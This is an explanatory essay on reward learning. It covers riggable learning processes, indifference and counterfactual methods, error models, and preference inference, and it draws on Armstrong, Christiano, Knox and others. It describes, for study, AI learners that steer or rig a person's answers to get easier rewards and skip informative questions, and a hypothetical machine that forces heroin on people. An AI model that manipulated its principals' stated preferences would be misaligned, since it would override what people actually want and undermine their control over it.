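A policy's value depends only on the probabilities of histories and the average reward function after each, so the two processes have the same best policies. The new set can always be the set of all deterministic environments, which fix in advance what the learner would observe after any sequence of actions. There are usually more of these than complete histories, which leaves a lot of freedom in choosing a reward function for each environment. A fit could fail only if two policies had different expected averages, which cannot happen in an unriggable process. According to *Learning and manipulating learning*, however, the set may have to include environments that are impossible in reality.

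The reward functions can also be ones that neither parent recommended. For the child with prior ξ₂, Armstrong and colleagues assign (3/2)R_B − ½R_D to the family in which both parents say "banker", and ½R_B + ½R_D to the families in which the parents disagree. These functions give rewards of 14.5 and 5.5, respectively. After the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to live in μ_BB or μ_BD, so the average reward is 10, the same as under R_B.

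*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more natural construction. A ghost has an opinion about the child's career. It possesses whichever parent the child chooses to ask and gives its own answer. If the ghost favours banking with probability P(μ_BB) + P(μ_BD), the child hears each answer with the same probability as before. Asking either parent now reveals the same fact, which is the ghost's opinion.

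The two stories differ once the child learns more. The original process is unriggable only if μ_BD and μ_DB are equally probable. Suppose the child starts from ξ₂ and finds its mother's diary, which shows that she will say "banker". The remaining possibilities are μ_BB and μ_BD, with probability ½ each. Asking the mother now leads to R_B for certain, while asking the father leads to it half the time, so the process has become riggable. Finding the ghost's diary would leave the process unriggable, because it would change what the child expects from both parents equally. Without an underlying fact, then, unriggability is a coincidence, and ordinary information tends to remove it.

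The theorem also applies to the chess player. Over a suitable set of environments, some uninfluenceable process would lead an agent to throw exactly the same games. So whether a learner is discovering facts depends partly on which environments its designer includes in the set.

### Giving up reward for certain

The robot with the levers chose a plan that was worse under both of its candidate reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*, which a policy does if some other policy is guaranteed to earn more according to every reward function the learning process could select. They show that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this.

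If the learning process is riggable, the learner can easily end up choosing an action that is worse under every reward function. In the earlier example, the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". If asking the mother subtracts 1 from both reward functions, then asking her is worse for a future banker, who gets 9 instead of 10, and for a future doctor, who gets 0 instead of 1. The child still asks her, because 9 as a banker is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor by asking its father.

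The second theorem generalizes this. A *relabelling* keeps the learning process the same but replaces the reward functions it selects with others, so that a mixture of the old functions becomes the same mixture of the new ones. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the learner's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

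The proof builds the relabelling. In a riggable process there must be a moment at which two actions lead to different average reward functions. The new functions all pay exactly 1 less after one action than after the other, but the function that the worse action selects is more generous overall. For the child, they could look like this:

| Reward function selected by | Reward for asking the mother | Reward for asking the father |
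|---|---|---|
| "Banker" | 1 | 2 |
| "Doctor" | −1 | 0 |

In each row, asking the father scores higher. But asking the mother selects the top row and scores 1, while asking the father selects the bottom row and scores 0, so the child asks the mother.

This theorem concerns what could happen with some set of reward functions. With the functions a designer has chosen, a riggable process may be harmless, as it was for Ruth's assistant when both jobs paid the same. But the designer is then relying on the rewards staying that way, and a change in the price of one job could be enough to give the assistant a reason to influence Ruth's answer.

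### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues tested these predictions by simulating the family in a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. The square north of the start contains money, and the one south of it contains a stethoscope. The episode ends when the agent enters either of these squares or walks into a wall. R_B gives 10 for reaching the money, R_D gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 per turn. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer determines its reward function. If it asks neither parent, each function keeps a weight of ½.

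The researchers compared a standard agent, which used this learning process unchanged, with what they called a counterfactual agent. The counterfactual agent treated the function it would have learned by walking three squares east as the correct one. That route reaches the mother and then ends at the wall, so for this agent the right career is the one the mother would name, whether or not anyone asks her. The researchers judged both agents by this standard, which they took to be correct.

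Each agent had 36 possible states, combining twelve positions with three beliefs (certain of R_B, certain of R_D, or evenly split). It learned by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each action in each state and adjusts the estimate each time the agent tries that action. During training, the agents made a random move one time in ten, and each episode lasted at most ten moves. The researchers ran the training 1,000 times for each setup and averaged the estimates.

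They used the priors ξ₁ and ξ₂ from above, a prior ξ_BD certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and a prior ξ_DD certain that both will say "doctor". The results for the best policies were:

| Prior | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own count | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξ_BD (riggable) | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
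| ξ_DD (riggable) | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| ξ₂ (unriggable but influenceable) | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| ξ₁ (uninfluenceable) | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

With ξ_BD, both agents know from the start that the mother will say "banker". The counterfactual agent goes to the money in one turn. The standard agent spends five turns walking to her and back, because only an answer in its history counts. It loses 0.4 this way under both reward functions, as we would expect from the second theorem.

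With ξ_DD, the standard agent avoids asking a question whose answer it can already predict. If it asks nobody, R_B keeps a weight of ½ and the money is worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it asks either parent, the answer will be "doctor", which reduces the most it could get to less than 1. By the mother's standard, the money is worth nothing, and the agent has only lost 0.1 for the turn.

With ξ₂, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. By its own count, it earns 9.7 or 0.7, depending on his answer. But in the half of cases where the parents disagree, it goes to the wrong square and its true reward is −0.3, so its true average is only 2.45. The counterfactual agent goes farther to ask the mother and earns 5.0 on average. With ξ₁, the parents always agree, so the counterfactual agent can also ask the nearer parent, and the two agents behave alike.

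The experiment confirms that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the policies that the theory predicts. It is weaker evidence of harm, because the true scores depend on the researchers' decision that the mother is right. Had they chosen the father, the standard agent would have done nothing wrong in the third case. An experiment with 36 states also cannot show how often a machine trained on human feedback would steer real people. Armstrong and colleagues point out that designers typically learn a reward function at one stage and maximise it at another, while their results concern machines that do both at once.

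### Making the learner indifferent

If a learner influences the answer because one answer is worth more to it than another, a designer can try to make all answers worth the same. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) collects several methods for this. They keep the original reward function and adjust the rewards the agent receives, so the designer doesn't need to understand that function in detail.

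One method is the *corrective reward*. When an agent switches from one reward function to another, it receives a one-off reward equal to the future reward it would have expected without the switch, minus the future reward it expects under the new function. Suppose that the child starts out with R_B, under which it expects 10, and a parent switches it to R_D, under which it expects 1. The child receives a corrective reward of 9. Its expected total is now 10 with either answer, so it has no reason to favour one parent over the other.

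It also has no reason to ask. If the child can keep R_B by staying silent and asking a question reduces its reward by 0.1, silence is worth 10 and asking 9.9. A corrective reward thus removes the motive to find out what a parent thinks as well as the motive to rig the answer. It works better when Ruth interrupts the assistant to change its job than when the assistant has to find out what she wants. The arrangement is also unstable. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* observes that an agent would neither gain nor lose in expectation by deleting its own corrective reward, so it has no incentive to keep it. Adding a small bonus to the corrective reward might help.

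A different method makes the reward depend on an event that the agent cannot affect. Suppose a robot's job at a concert is to give wristbands to adults at the door and later sell drinks to anyone wearing one. It earns reward for judging ages correctly without bothering people for identification, and for serving drinks to people with wristbands. If it earned only the first reward, it would give wristbands to people who look old enough. Because it earns both, it gives wristbands to everybody so that it can sell more drinks. A human also checks the identification of one customer in a hundred, chosen at random, and corrects any mistake.

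The designer can count rewards only for customers whom the human checks, and use their identification to decide whether they should be drinking. Since the robot cannot tell beforehand which customers will be checked, it treats everyone as if they will be, and gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults. In Ruth's case, on one evening in a hundred, a friend could ask her privately what she wants, and only those evenings would count. This works as long as the assistant can neither predict those evenings nor affect what Ruth tells her friend, which may be hard to guarantee for a machine in her house.

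### What the person would have said

*Counterfactual learning* replaces the answer the person gives with the answer she would have given if the learner had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. An instruction to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago is uninfluenceable. An instruction to maximise whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now is highly riggable, since the agent can write the note itself. The counterfactual instruction is to maximise what someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the note would otherwise have been.

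To apply this to any learning process ρ, the designer chooses a default policy π and defines the correct reward function in each environment by what ρ would have concluded if the learner had followed π there:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

The learner does not have to follow π. It uses whatever evidence it has to work out which environment it is in, and from that, what the result of following π would have been. Because the rule η_π depends only on the environment, the new process is uninfluenceable by definition. This is how the counterfactual agent in the gridworld could know its career without visiting its mother.

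The default policy can be one that nobody would want the learner to follow. At the concert, the designer could reward the robot for serving people who would have had wristbands if it had checked everyone's identification. Checking everyone would annoy the customers, but the robot doesn't have to do it, because the policy is only used to define the reward. With this reward, the robot again serves only people it believes to be adults.

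Choosing a default is harder for a declaration. If the default for Ruth's assistant is "stay switched off", it never asks her anything, so the weights remain at ½ each. The default has to include asking her at some time and in some words, and both may affect what she says. Her hunger affects her answer if the default is to ask at six, but not if it is to ask after lunch. The method stops the assistant from choosing the time to suit itself, but the designer has to choose one instead. In the gridworld, the designer's choice of default gave the mother authority over the father.

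The method also takes away some of Ruth's control. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* concedes that the method is useless if people are to have control over the agent in the actual world. Suppose Ruth would have said "cooking" at six, but the assistant spills oil on the bed linen at five and she now tells it to do the laundry. Her new instruction results from what the assistant did, so it does not change the counterfactual answer. The designer would have to foresee the case and write it into the candidate reward functions.

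Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer of an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal rigorously in advance. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change. Such a compromise seems better for a household assistant, since Ruth would probably tolerate a badly timed question more readily than a machine that disregards her corrections.

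Armstrong and colleagues remove riggability by algebra alone, without imagining what anyone would have said. After each action, they add a compensating function that keeps the expected average the same. Suppose one action always leads to R_cook, the default, and another leads to R_cook or R_wash with equal probability. After the second action, the correction changes these to (3/2)R_cook − ½R_wash and ½R_cook + ½R_wash, which average to R_cook. But half the time, the assistant now loses reward for every clean shirt, although neither original function penalizes clean shirts.

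### Uninfluenceable and still wrong

A learning process can be uninfluenceable and still learn the wrong thing. Suppose a robot lives with an adult, who knows which job needs doing, and an infant, who answers at random. If the first answer determines which job the robot should do, the robot will ask the infant, who is nearer, to save a step. A designer can make the process uninfluenceable by counting only the adult's answer. But the process would also be uninfluenceable if only the infant's answer counted, if the robot had to find out what the adult wants and do the opposite, or if it never learned anything.

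In a comment published with *Learning and manipulating learning*, a reader takes the objection further. Suppose the learning process gives probability 1, after every history, to a reward function that measures how much the person smiles. Nothing the learner does can change that probability, so the process is unriggable, and uninfluenceable as well. Yet the learner has a strong incentive to drug the person into smiling. The reader concludes that the property does not provide the protection its name implies and that this line of mathematics is probably a dead end.

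The example is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. Uninfluenceability concerns how a reward function is selected, and no condition on selection can guarantee that the function is good. Ruth needs uninfluenceability as well as good candidate reward functions, because an assistant with excellent candidates could still steer her towards the one that is easiest to satisfy.

A harder objection to answer, from the same commenter, is that if people really can be influenced, a prior under which their answers reveal only fixed facts misdescribes them. A machine that relies on it might then behave unsafely or very inefficiently. The commenter would first look for constraints on the real environment, and build them into the prior only if the environment lacks them. In Ruth's house, a constraint on the environment could be that she gives her instructions before the assistant is switched on.

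Asking people what they want can also change what they want. When the assistant asks Ruth about dinner, it may learn something about her, she may learn something about herself, and she may form a preference she did not have a minute earlier. A good friend who helps her decide has the same effects on her as a manipulator, and it is difficult to write a definition that permits one and forbids the other. The difficulty disappears if we model her values as fixed before the assistant acts. Assistance games, a rival way of setting up the problem, start from that assumption. Rohin Shah notes in a comment quoted in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that they contain a true reward function by construction.

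## Whether a declaration defines values or is evidence of them

Suppose the assistant asks Ruth which job she wants, and she says "cooking" when she meant "washing". In the classical setup, her slip makes cooking the right job. Most people would say that washing was the right job all along and Ruth misreported it.

A declaration can be read as *defining* the correct reward function, just as signing a contract creates an obligation. It can also be read as fallible *evidence* of values that Ruth had before anyone asked about them. The child who lets a parent's answer settle its career treats that answer as a definition. In assistance games, what people say and do is evidence of their values.

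*Learning values, or defining them?* illustrates the difference by asking whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars, and who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. Nobody has searched space well enough to be sure about the teapot, but we feel that the question has an answer, since a probe in the right place would have found it. In the football match, Diego Maradona scored Argentina's first goal with his hand, and the referee allowed it. We already know everything relevant about the match, and whether Argentina properly won depends on whether winning means having the official result or having played by the rules.

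According to the same post, most proposals for learning values claim to estimate a true reward function R by some procedure P, but supply only P. Someone who believes in R will try to fix a fault in P by bringing P closer to R, which nobody has satisfactorily defined. The post instead recommends asking whether P is a good definition of human values, even to people who think a true R exists.

A supporter of the definition reading can handle Ruth's slip by refining the definition. If the correct job is the last one she names before bedtime, she can correct herself when the assistant reaches for a pan. But this definition seems better because it comes closer to what we would naturally call what Ruth wanted. The supporter could answer that what she wanted is itself only another declaration, such as what she would say if someone pointed out her mistake. Dinner is a poor test of this dispute because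 Ruth plainly had a job in mind before she spoke, and the choice of reading matters more when she has none in mind.

### How much a fallible answer is worth

Suppose that Ruth names the job she wants correctly nine times in ten, whichever job it is. If p is the probability that she wants cooking before she answers, Bayes' rule gives

P(R_cook | "cooking") = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

- For p = 0.5, this is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90.
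- For p = 0.2, it is 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69.
- For p = 0.05, it is 0.045 / 0.14 = 0.32.

Ruth's answer is equally reliable each time, but if she rarely wants cooking, a larger share of her "cooking" answers are slips. In the last case the assistant does the laundry, although Ruth has just told it to cook. Whenever p is below 0.1, a single request for cooking is not enough to make the assistant cook, whereas an assistant that treated her answer as a definition would obey. Treating her answer as evidence lets the assistant correct Ruth's mistakes, but it also lets the assistant overrule an unusual request that is sincere.

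The assistant could ask again. With p = 0.2, a second answer of "cooking" raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.95 if errors in the two answers are independent. But if Ruth said "cooking" because she was watching a cookery programme, she may well say it again for the same reason, and the assistant would learn nothing from the repetition.

All these figures assume that she is right nine times in ten. If she were right only six times in ten, her answer would raise a prior of 0.2 to just 0.27, and the assistant should do the laundry. An assumption about how a person's declarations relate to what they value is called an *error model*. The definition reading doesn't need one, because a declaration that defines the correct reward function cannot be mistaken about it.

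### Whether fixed values prevent steering

If Ruth's answer is evidence of her values and does not define them, steering it would not change what she values. In 2016, in the comments on a post by Stuart Armstrong, several researchers argued about whether that is enough to protect her.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. Its cooperative version is an assistance game in which the person knows the reward function and the machine does not. In the post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) argued that both methods leave the model of the person underspecified, so a machine that could predict and manipulate people would force them to confirm whichever reward function was easiest to maximise.

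Paul Christiano replied that he could not construct any Bayesian agent that behaves this way. In the usual approach, the designer specifies how a person's statements depend on their preferences, which are fixed before the machine first acts. Suppose the machine can make someone say that they like death. If it recognises that it caused the statement, it does not treat the statement as evidence. If it does not recognise this, it has no reason to cause the statement. Christiano concluded that steering arises only if designers write the update rule directly, as in "accept whatever people say", or place the person's preferences causally downstream of the machine's actions. He did not expect designers to do either. (The riggable processes in the previous section had update rules of the first kind.)

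Jessica Taylor supported him with a calculation. In it, a machine assigns a probability of 0.4 to a person liking heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, and going without is worth 0. The person then says whether they like it, even if the machine hasn't administered it, and the machine assumes that they are right 80 percent of the time. Administering heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1 and yields no extra information, so the machine doesn't do it.

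The machine assigns a probability of 0.56 to a person on heroin denying that they like it, when that person would probably ask for more. But this poor forecast also removes the incentive for manipulation.

Taylor then described a machine that would manipulate the person. It uses an accurate model to predict what the person will say and the 80 percent model to interpret it. It predicts that the person will claim to like heroin, and that this will raise the probability that they like it from 0.4 to 0.73. It therefore calculates that administering the drug is worth 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5 = 2.3, and administers it. Taylor knew of nobody who had advocated such a design, and Christiano considered it unusual.

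Armstrong answered that the two models need not conflict. The machine can assume that people always do what is best for them and also predict, correctly, that someone will refuse heroin now but ask for more after a forced injection. The assumption and the prediction are consistent if the person's reward function makes heroin good when some event X has happened and bad otherwise, where X is a minor event that happens only when the machine forces the drug on them. According to this reward function, the person had this preference from the beginning. By the same logic, if the machine threatens someone with a gun and orders them to report perfect happiness, it will conclude that they enjoy being threatened in this way.

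Armstrong's example doesn't refute Christiano, because the machine in it cannot alter the reward function it is trying to discover, and its learning process can be uninfluenceable. But the machine still forces heroin on people, because its error model treats everything they do as sensible. Making values a fixed fact therefore protects people only as well as the error model does. Armstrong said he had not adopted the approach because "I haven't seen a decent Bayesian approach proposed". Christiano agreed in part. He thought specifying how observations relate to preferences was very difficult and doubted that anyone would manage it, but he considered this a more direct objection than the one about manipulation.

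### Why behaviour cannot reveal the error model

Declarations alone are not enough to learn both a person's values and the error model, because different combinations of the two can fit the same declarations. Suppose Ruth's preference between cooking and washing is the same every evening, and she says "cooking" on 90 evenings out of 100. She may want cooking and be right nine times in ten, want washing and be wrong nine times in ten, or have no preference and tend to say "cooking" anyway. The assistant could also watch whether she enjoys her dinner, but then it needs a model of how looking pleased relates to being pleased.

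Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is general. They assume that the learner knows the environment perfectly and knows the person's policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every state, so further observation cannot teach the learner anything. A *planner*, p, is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the person's skills, biases and lapses. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the person's conduct if p(R) = π.

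For every reward function, there is a compatible planner. The proof takes one line: let the planner produce π whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three pairs that fit any conduct whatever:

| Planner | Reward function | Ruth asks for risotto because … |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | asking for it is the best thing she could do |
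| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | asking for it is the worst thing she could do |
| Indifferent: follows the same policy for every reward function | 0 for everything | that is what she does |

Declarations cannot show which row of the table is correct, because making a declaration is part of Ruth's behavior. If she insists that she likes risotto, each row explains that too. Watching her in more kitchens would not help either, since the same pairs fit her behavior there.

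More sensible accounts of Ruth also have opposites that no observation can distinguish from them. Suppose she likes risotto and usually gets what she likes, but underestimates how long it takes to cook. The opposite account reverses the sign of her reward function and gives her a planner that reverses it again before doing exactly what the original planner did. In this account, she hates risotto and pursues what she hates, with the same misjudgement about time.

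When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Adding a few lines to any such program applies the planner to the reward function, which yields the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into any row of the table. The programs for the three pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible. The mirror image of a sensible account also needs only a few extra lines, so preferring simpler accounts does not rule it out.

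A sensible account is probably much longer, since it has to state how strong each of Ruth's biases is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. The other steps assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the correct account of Ruth is a single character, but there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

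A learner that knows nothing about the reward function has no safe policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward obtained. For any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Suppose one of two jobs is worth 1 to Ruth and the other −1, and the learner doesn't know which. Doing the wrong one gives a regret of 2, the worst possible. Choosing at random earns 0 on average, which gives a regret of 1, half the worst possible.

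The solution is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, assumptions about the planner or the reward function that nobody can derive from observation alone. People constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and they often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Even a weak assumption can help a lot. If the assistant assumes that Ruth is right more often than wrong, and that she cares which job gets done, then her 90 evenings of "cooking" point clearly to cooking.

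A comment on *Reward learning summary* proposes a more general assumption. It would test each planner on randomly chosen reward functions and give a higher prior probability to planners that earn more, because creatures with such planners are more likely to exist. This would heavily penalise the anti-rational planner and also penalise the indifferent one. But a perfectly rational planner would score highest, and if Ruth were perfectly rational, she would have wanted everything she did, including burning the rice. The proposal would therefore need a second assumption about which wants are plausible.

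*Reward learning summary* itself suggests using people's opinions and stories about their own values, emotions and rationality as normative assumptions. Declarations would then help determine what counts as an error. Treating declarations as evidence would therefore also partly define Ruth's values, because a designer has to decide which of her statements about herself to trust, and her behaviour cannot show whether the choice was right.

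### Testing error models on people

Researchers can test an error model if they know the right answers in advance. They usually teach people a reward function, ask them to compare pieces of behaviour, and check which model best predicts their choices.

Many systems that learn from comparisons assume that people prefer whichever piece of behaviour has the higher total reward, with some noise. If S_A and S_B are the two totals, the model gives A a probability of

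1 / (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B))

Equal totals give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. On this model, Ruth makes most of her mistakes when the options are almost equally good.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where the behaviour is leading. Suppose two short clips start when the rice has just gone into the pan. In one, the assistant stirs. In the other, it wanders off for long enough to burn the risotto. Nobody eats in either clip, so both totals are 0 and the usual model predicts that Ruth is equally likely to prefer either. Knox and colleagues replace the total with regret, which here measures how far each action falls short of the best available one. At the start, the best policy is worth 7. Stirring is consistent with that policy, so its regret is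 0, while wandering off leads to a burnt risotto worth −5, so its regret is 12. The regret model predicts that Ruth will almost certainly prefer the first clip.

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them to steer a delivery van around a grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. Coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or preferred hitting the sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

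Each model's score was its average loss, which is lower when the model gave more probability to the answers people chose. Guessing scored 0.69, which corresponds to giving the chosen answer a probability of about 50 percent. The total-reward model scored 0.62, typically giving the chosen answer about 54 percent, and the regret model scored 0.57, typically giving it about 57 percent. The regret model fit people's answers better than the total-reward model, but neither predicted individual answers well.

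A better error model mattered most when data was scarce. With samples of up to about 90 preferences, reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the total-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

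A learner with the wrong error model can also confuse what a person wants with how to get it. If Ruth answers according to regret but the learner assumes she adds up rewards, the learner will record her dislike of an unattended pan as a penalty in her reward function. That penalty may be wrong in another kitchen, because how bad it is to leave the pan depends on the hob. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of interpreting regret-based answers as if they were based on summed rewards.

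Both models assume that Ruth knows what happened. Suppose the assistant hides the dirty pans in a cupboard, and she looks at the empty worktop and says "well done". A learner that assumes she saw everything will infer that she doesn't mind dirty pans in the cupboard. To infer instead that she wants a clean kitchen, the learner needs to model what she believed when she spoke, which is the subject of *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). Modelling her beliefs adds another unknown, since "well done" could come from someone who wants clean pans and doesn't know the dirty ones are in the cupboard, or from someone who knows and doesn't care.

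Researchers can also try to get people to answer as the error model assumes, instead of adjusting the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this on the van task. The first was to show 39 people each route's total reward and 43 others its regret, without telling them to use it, while a control group of 42 saw neither. Each group's answers fitted the model based on the quantity it was shown significantly better than the control group's did. This shows that people can be influenced, but the method isn't practical, because a designer who could display the true rewards wouldn't need to learn them.

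Next, they trained people to calculate either regret or total reward and to base their answers on it, with ten people in each group and 50 comparisons per person. Both kinds of training made answers fit the intended model significantly better. The reward functions learned after training in regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned without training, but training in total reward gave comparatively poor results.

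When the researchers trained people on the van and then tested them on a spaceship with different rewards, only the training in total reward carried over. They suspect that fatigue affected the group trained in regret, because regret is harder to calculate and people in that group reported more trouble concentrating. Finally, they changed only the wording of the question, which moved answers towards the intended model, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

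Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they were changing how people express their reward function, not the function itself. This claim is reasonable in their experiments, because the researchers had supplied the function as a scoring rule. With Ruth's values, nobody could check whether training had taught her to report them more clearly or had changed them. They also cite evidence that people who label data sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will shape a learning system, in order to instil the norms they think it should have. These people are giving instructions, so a learner that treats their answers as reports of their judgement will misinterpret them.

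### When the question shapes the answer

Teaching people a scoring rule ensures that they have something to report, but it is less clear that people have settled values of their own on every subject. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described a pattern now known as *preference reversal*. They offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings. One bet in each pair had a high chance of a small prize, and the other had a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one.

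Suppose Ruth can choose between a ticket with a 9 in 10 chance of £10 and a ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of £90. She chooses the first. When asked the lowest price she would accept for each, she says £8 for the first and £12 for the second. She therefore prefers the first ticket to the second, the second ticket to £10 in cash, and £10 in cash to the first ticket. These preferences are circular, which violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so no utility function fits all three.

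If her answers are evidence of her values, at least one of them contains an error. Her choices may be reliable while large prizes lead her to set her prices too high, or her prices may be reliable while she is too timid when choosing. Both error models fit what she said, but they imply different answers about which ticket she values more. If her answers define her values, a designer has to decide whether choosing or pricing determines what she values, and there may be no further fact that could make that decision wrong.

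Other experiments show that irrelevant details can affect people's answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, with an apparently larger effect for chocolate than for wine. They also cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. In a study by Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational response to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

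None of this proves that people have no underlying values. A thermometer reads higher in direct sunlight, but the air still has a temperature. We are confident about that temperature because different instruments agree once we correct for things like sunlight. A comparable test would let Ruth notice the circle, think it over, and start again from several different questions. If she always ended up with the same ticket, we could reasonably say that she had valued it more all along. If the result depended on which question came first, that question would have helped create her preference.

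*Reward learning summary* predicts that the second outcome will be common. It describes human values as underdefined, changeable and open to manipulation, and says that resolving these problems is much closer to defining values than to discovering them. This seems too strong for Ruth's dinner but about right for some larger questions, such as how much of her savings she should leave to people not yet born. She may never have thought about that, and the first person to ask her will have some influence on her answer.

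If asking a question can create a preference, Christiano's defence of the view that declarations are evidence of values loses one of its premises. A preference created this way is caused by the machine that asked the question, whatever the designer's model assumes.

One response is to look for something more stable than Ruth's answers. Christiano reported, cautioning that he might have misunderstood, that the computer scientist Stuart Russell believed roughly that people have preferences about how to deliberate, and that a machine should learn these and then carry out the deliberation, instead of directly learning a person's opinion on every difficult question. Ruth may have no view yet about her savings, but she may already know that she wants to hear from her sister before deciding and doesn't want a salesman in the room.

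Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, doubted that most people have this kind of knowledge either. He worried that they don't know how to find out what they value, or wrongly believe they do. An anonymous commenter who had worked on inverse reinforcement learning thought such methods were meant for short-term, practical preferences, not the whole of human values. Ruth's choice between cooking and washing is a preference of that kind. An error model is more likely to be right there, because she can soon tell the assistant whether it got the job wrong.

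## What statements about one environment leave undetermined in others

Even if Ruth never makes a mistake, her statements about one house can leave open what she would want in another. Suppose the assistant is in house A and has time to fetch only one of two things on a table, a key or a coin. The key opens a pantry with food in it. The coin is worth 1 to Ruth, and she tells the assistant to take the key.

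At least two reward functions are consistent with her instruction. R_food gives 5 for food and nothing for a key, while R_key gives 5 for a key and nothing for food. In house A, the assistant always opens the pantry once it has the key, so the two functions assign the same value to everything that can happen there. In house B, a key of the same kind opens nothing, so getting it is worth 5 under R_key and nothing under R_food.

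| House | Reward function | Take the key | Take the coin | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | R_food | 5 | 1 | key |
| A | R_key | 5 | 1 | key |
| B | R_food | 0 | 1 | coin |
| B | R_key | 5 | 1 | key |

More questions about house A wouldn't distinguish the two functions. Ruth could say exactly how much better the key is than the coin, and the answer would be 4 under either function. A function that gives 2 for the key and 3 for the food also fits, as does any other pair of values that adds up to 5. The assistant could ask what she would want if the pantry were empty, but that question is about a different environment.

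A reward function is *identifiable* if the available data single it out, up to changes that never affect a choice. An assistant that never leaves house A doesn't need an identifiable reward function, since it only has to fetch the key. Ruth's reasons start to matter when conditions change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour cannot show directly how people would respond to a much lower one. Economists therefore estimated what car owners want and used those estimates to calculate what they would do under other taxes.

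### How reward can move from ends to means

The two houses illustrate a general rule. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that this action leads to state s′. Now choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, called a *potential*, and define a new reward function:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards. At each step, the learner gains the expected potential of the next state and loses the potential of the current one. Over an episode, these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential at the start and at the end. If the final potential is zero, the total changes by the same amount for every policy, so r and r′ have the same best policies. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published this construction in 1999 to speed up training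 without changing which policies are best.

In house A, take γ = 1 and a potential of 5 for holding the key or the food, and 0 otherwise:

| Step in house A | r (food is worth 5) | Change in potential | r′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 0 | 5 − 0 | 5 |
| Try the pantry door | 0 | 5 − 5 | 0 |
| Serve the food | 5 | 0 − 5 | 0 |
| Take the coin instead | 1 | 0 − 0 | 1 |

The last column shows R_key. In house B, trying the door leads to nothing, so the formula would give −5 for that step and cancel the 5 for the key. But a learner that brings its table of rewards from house A still has 0 for that step, because in house A the door led to food. The new function was equivalent to the old one only under house A's dynamics.

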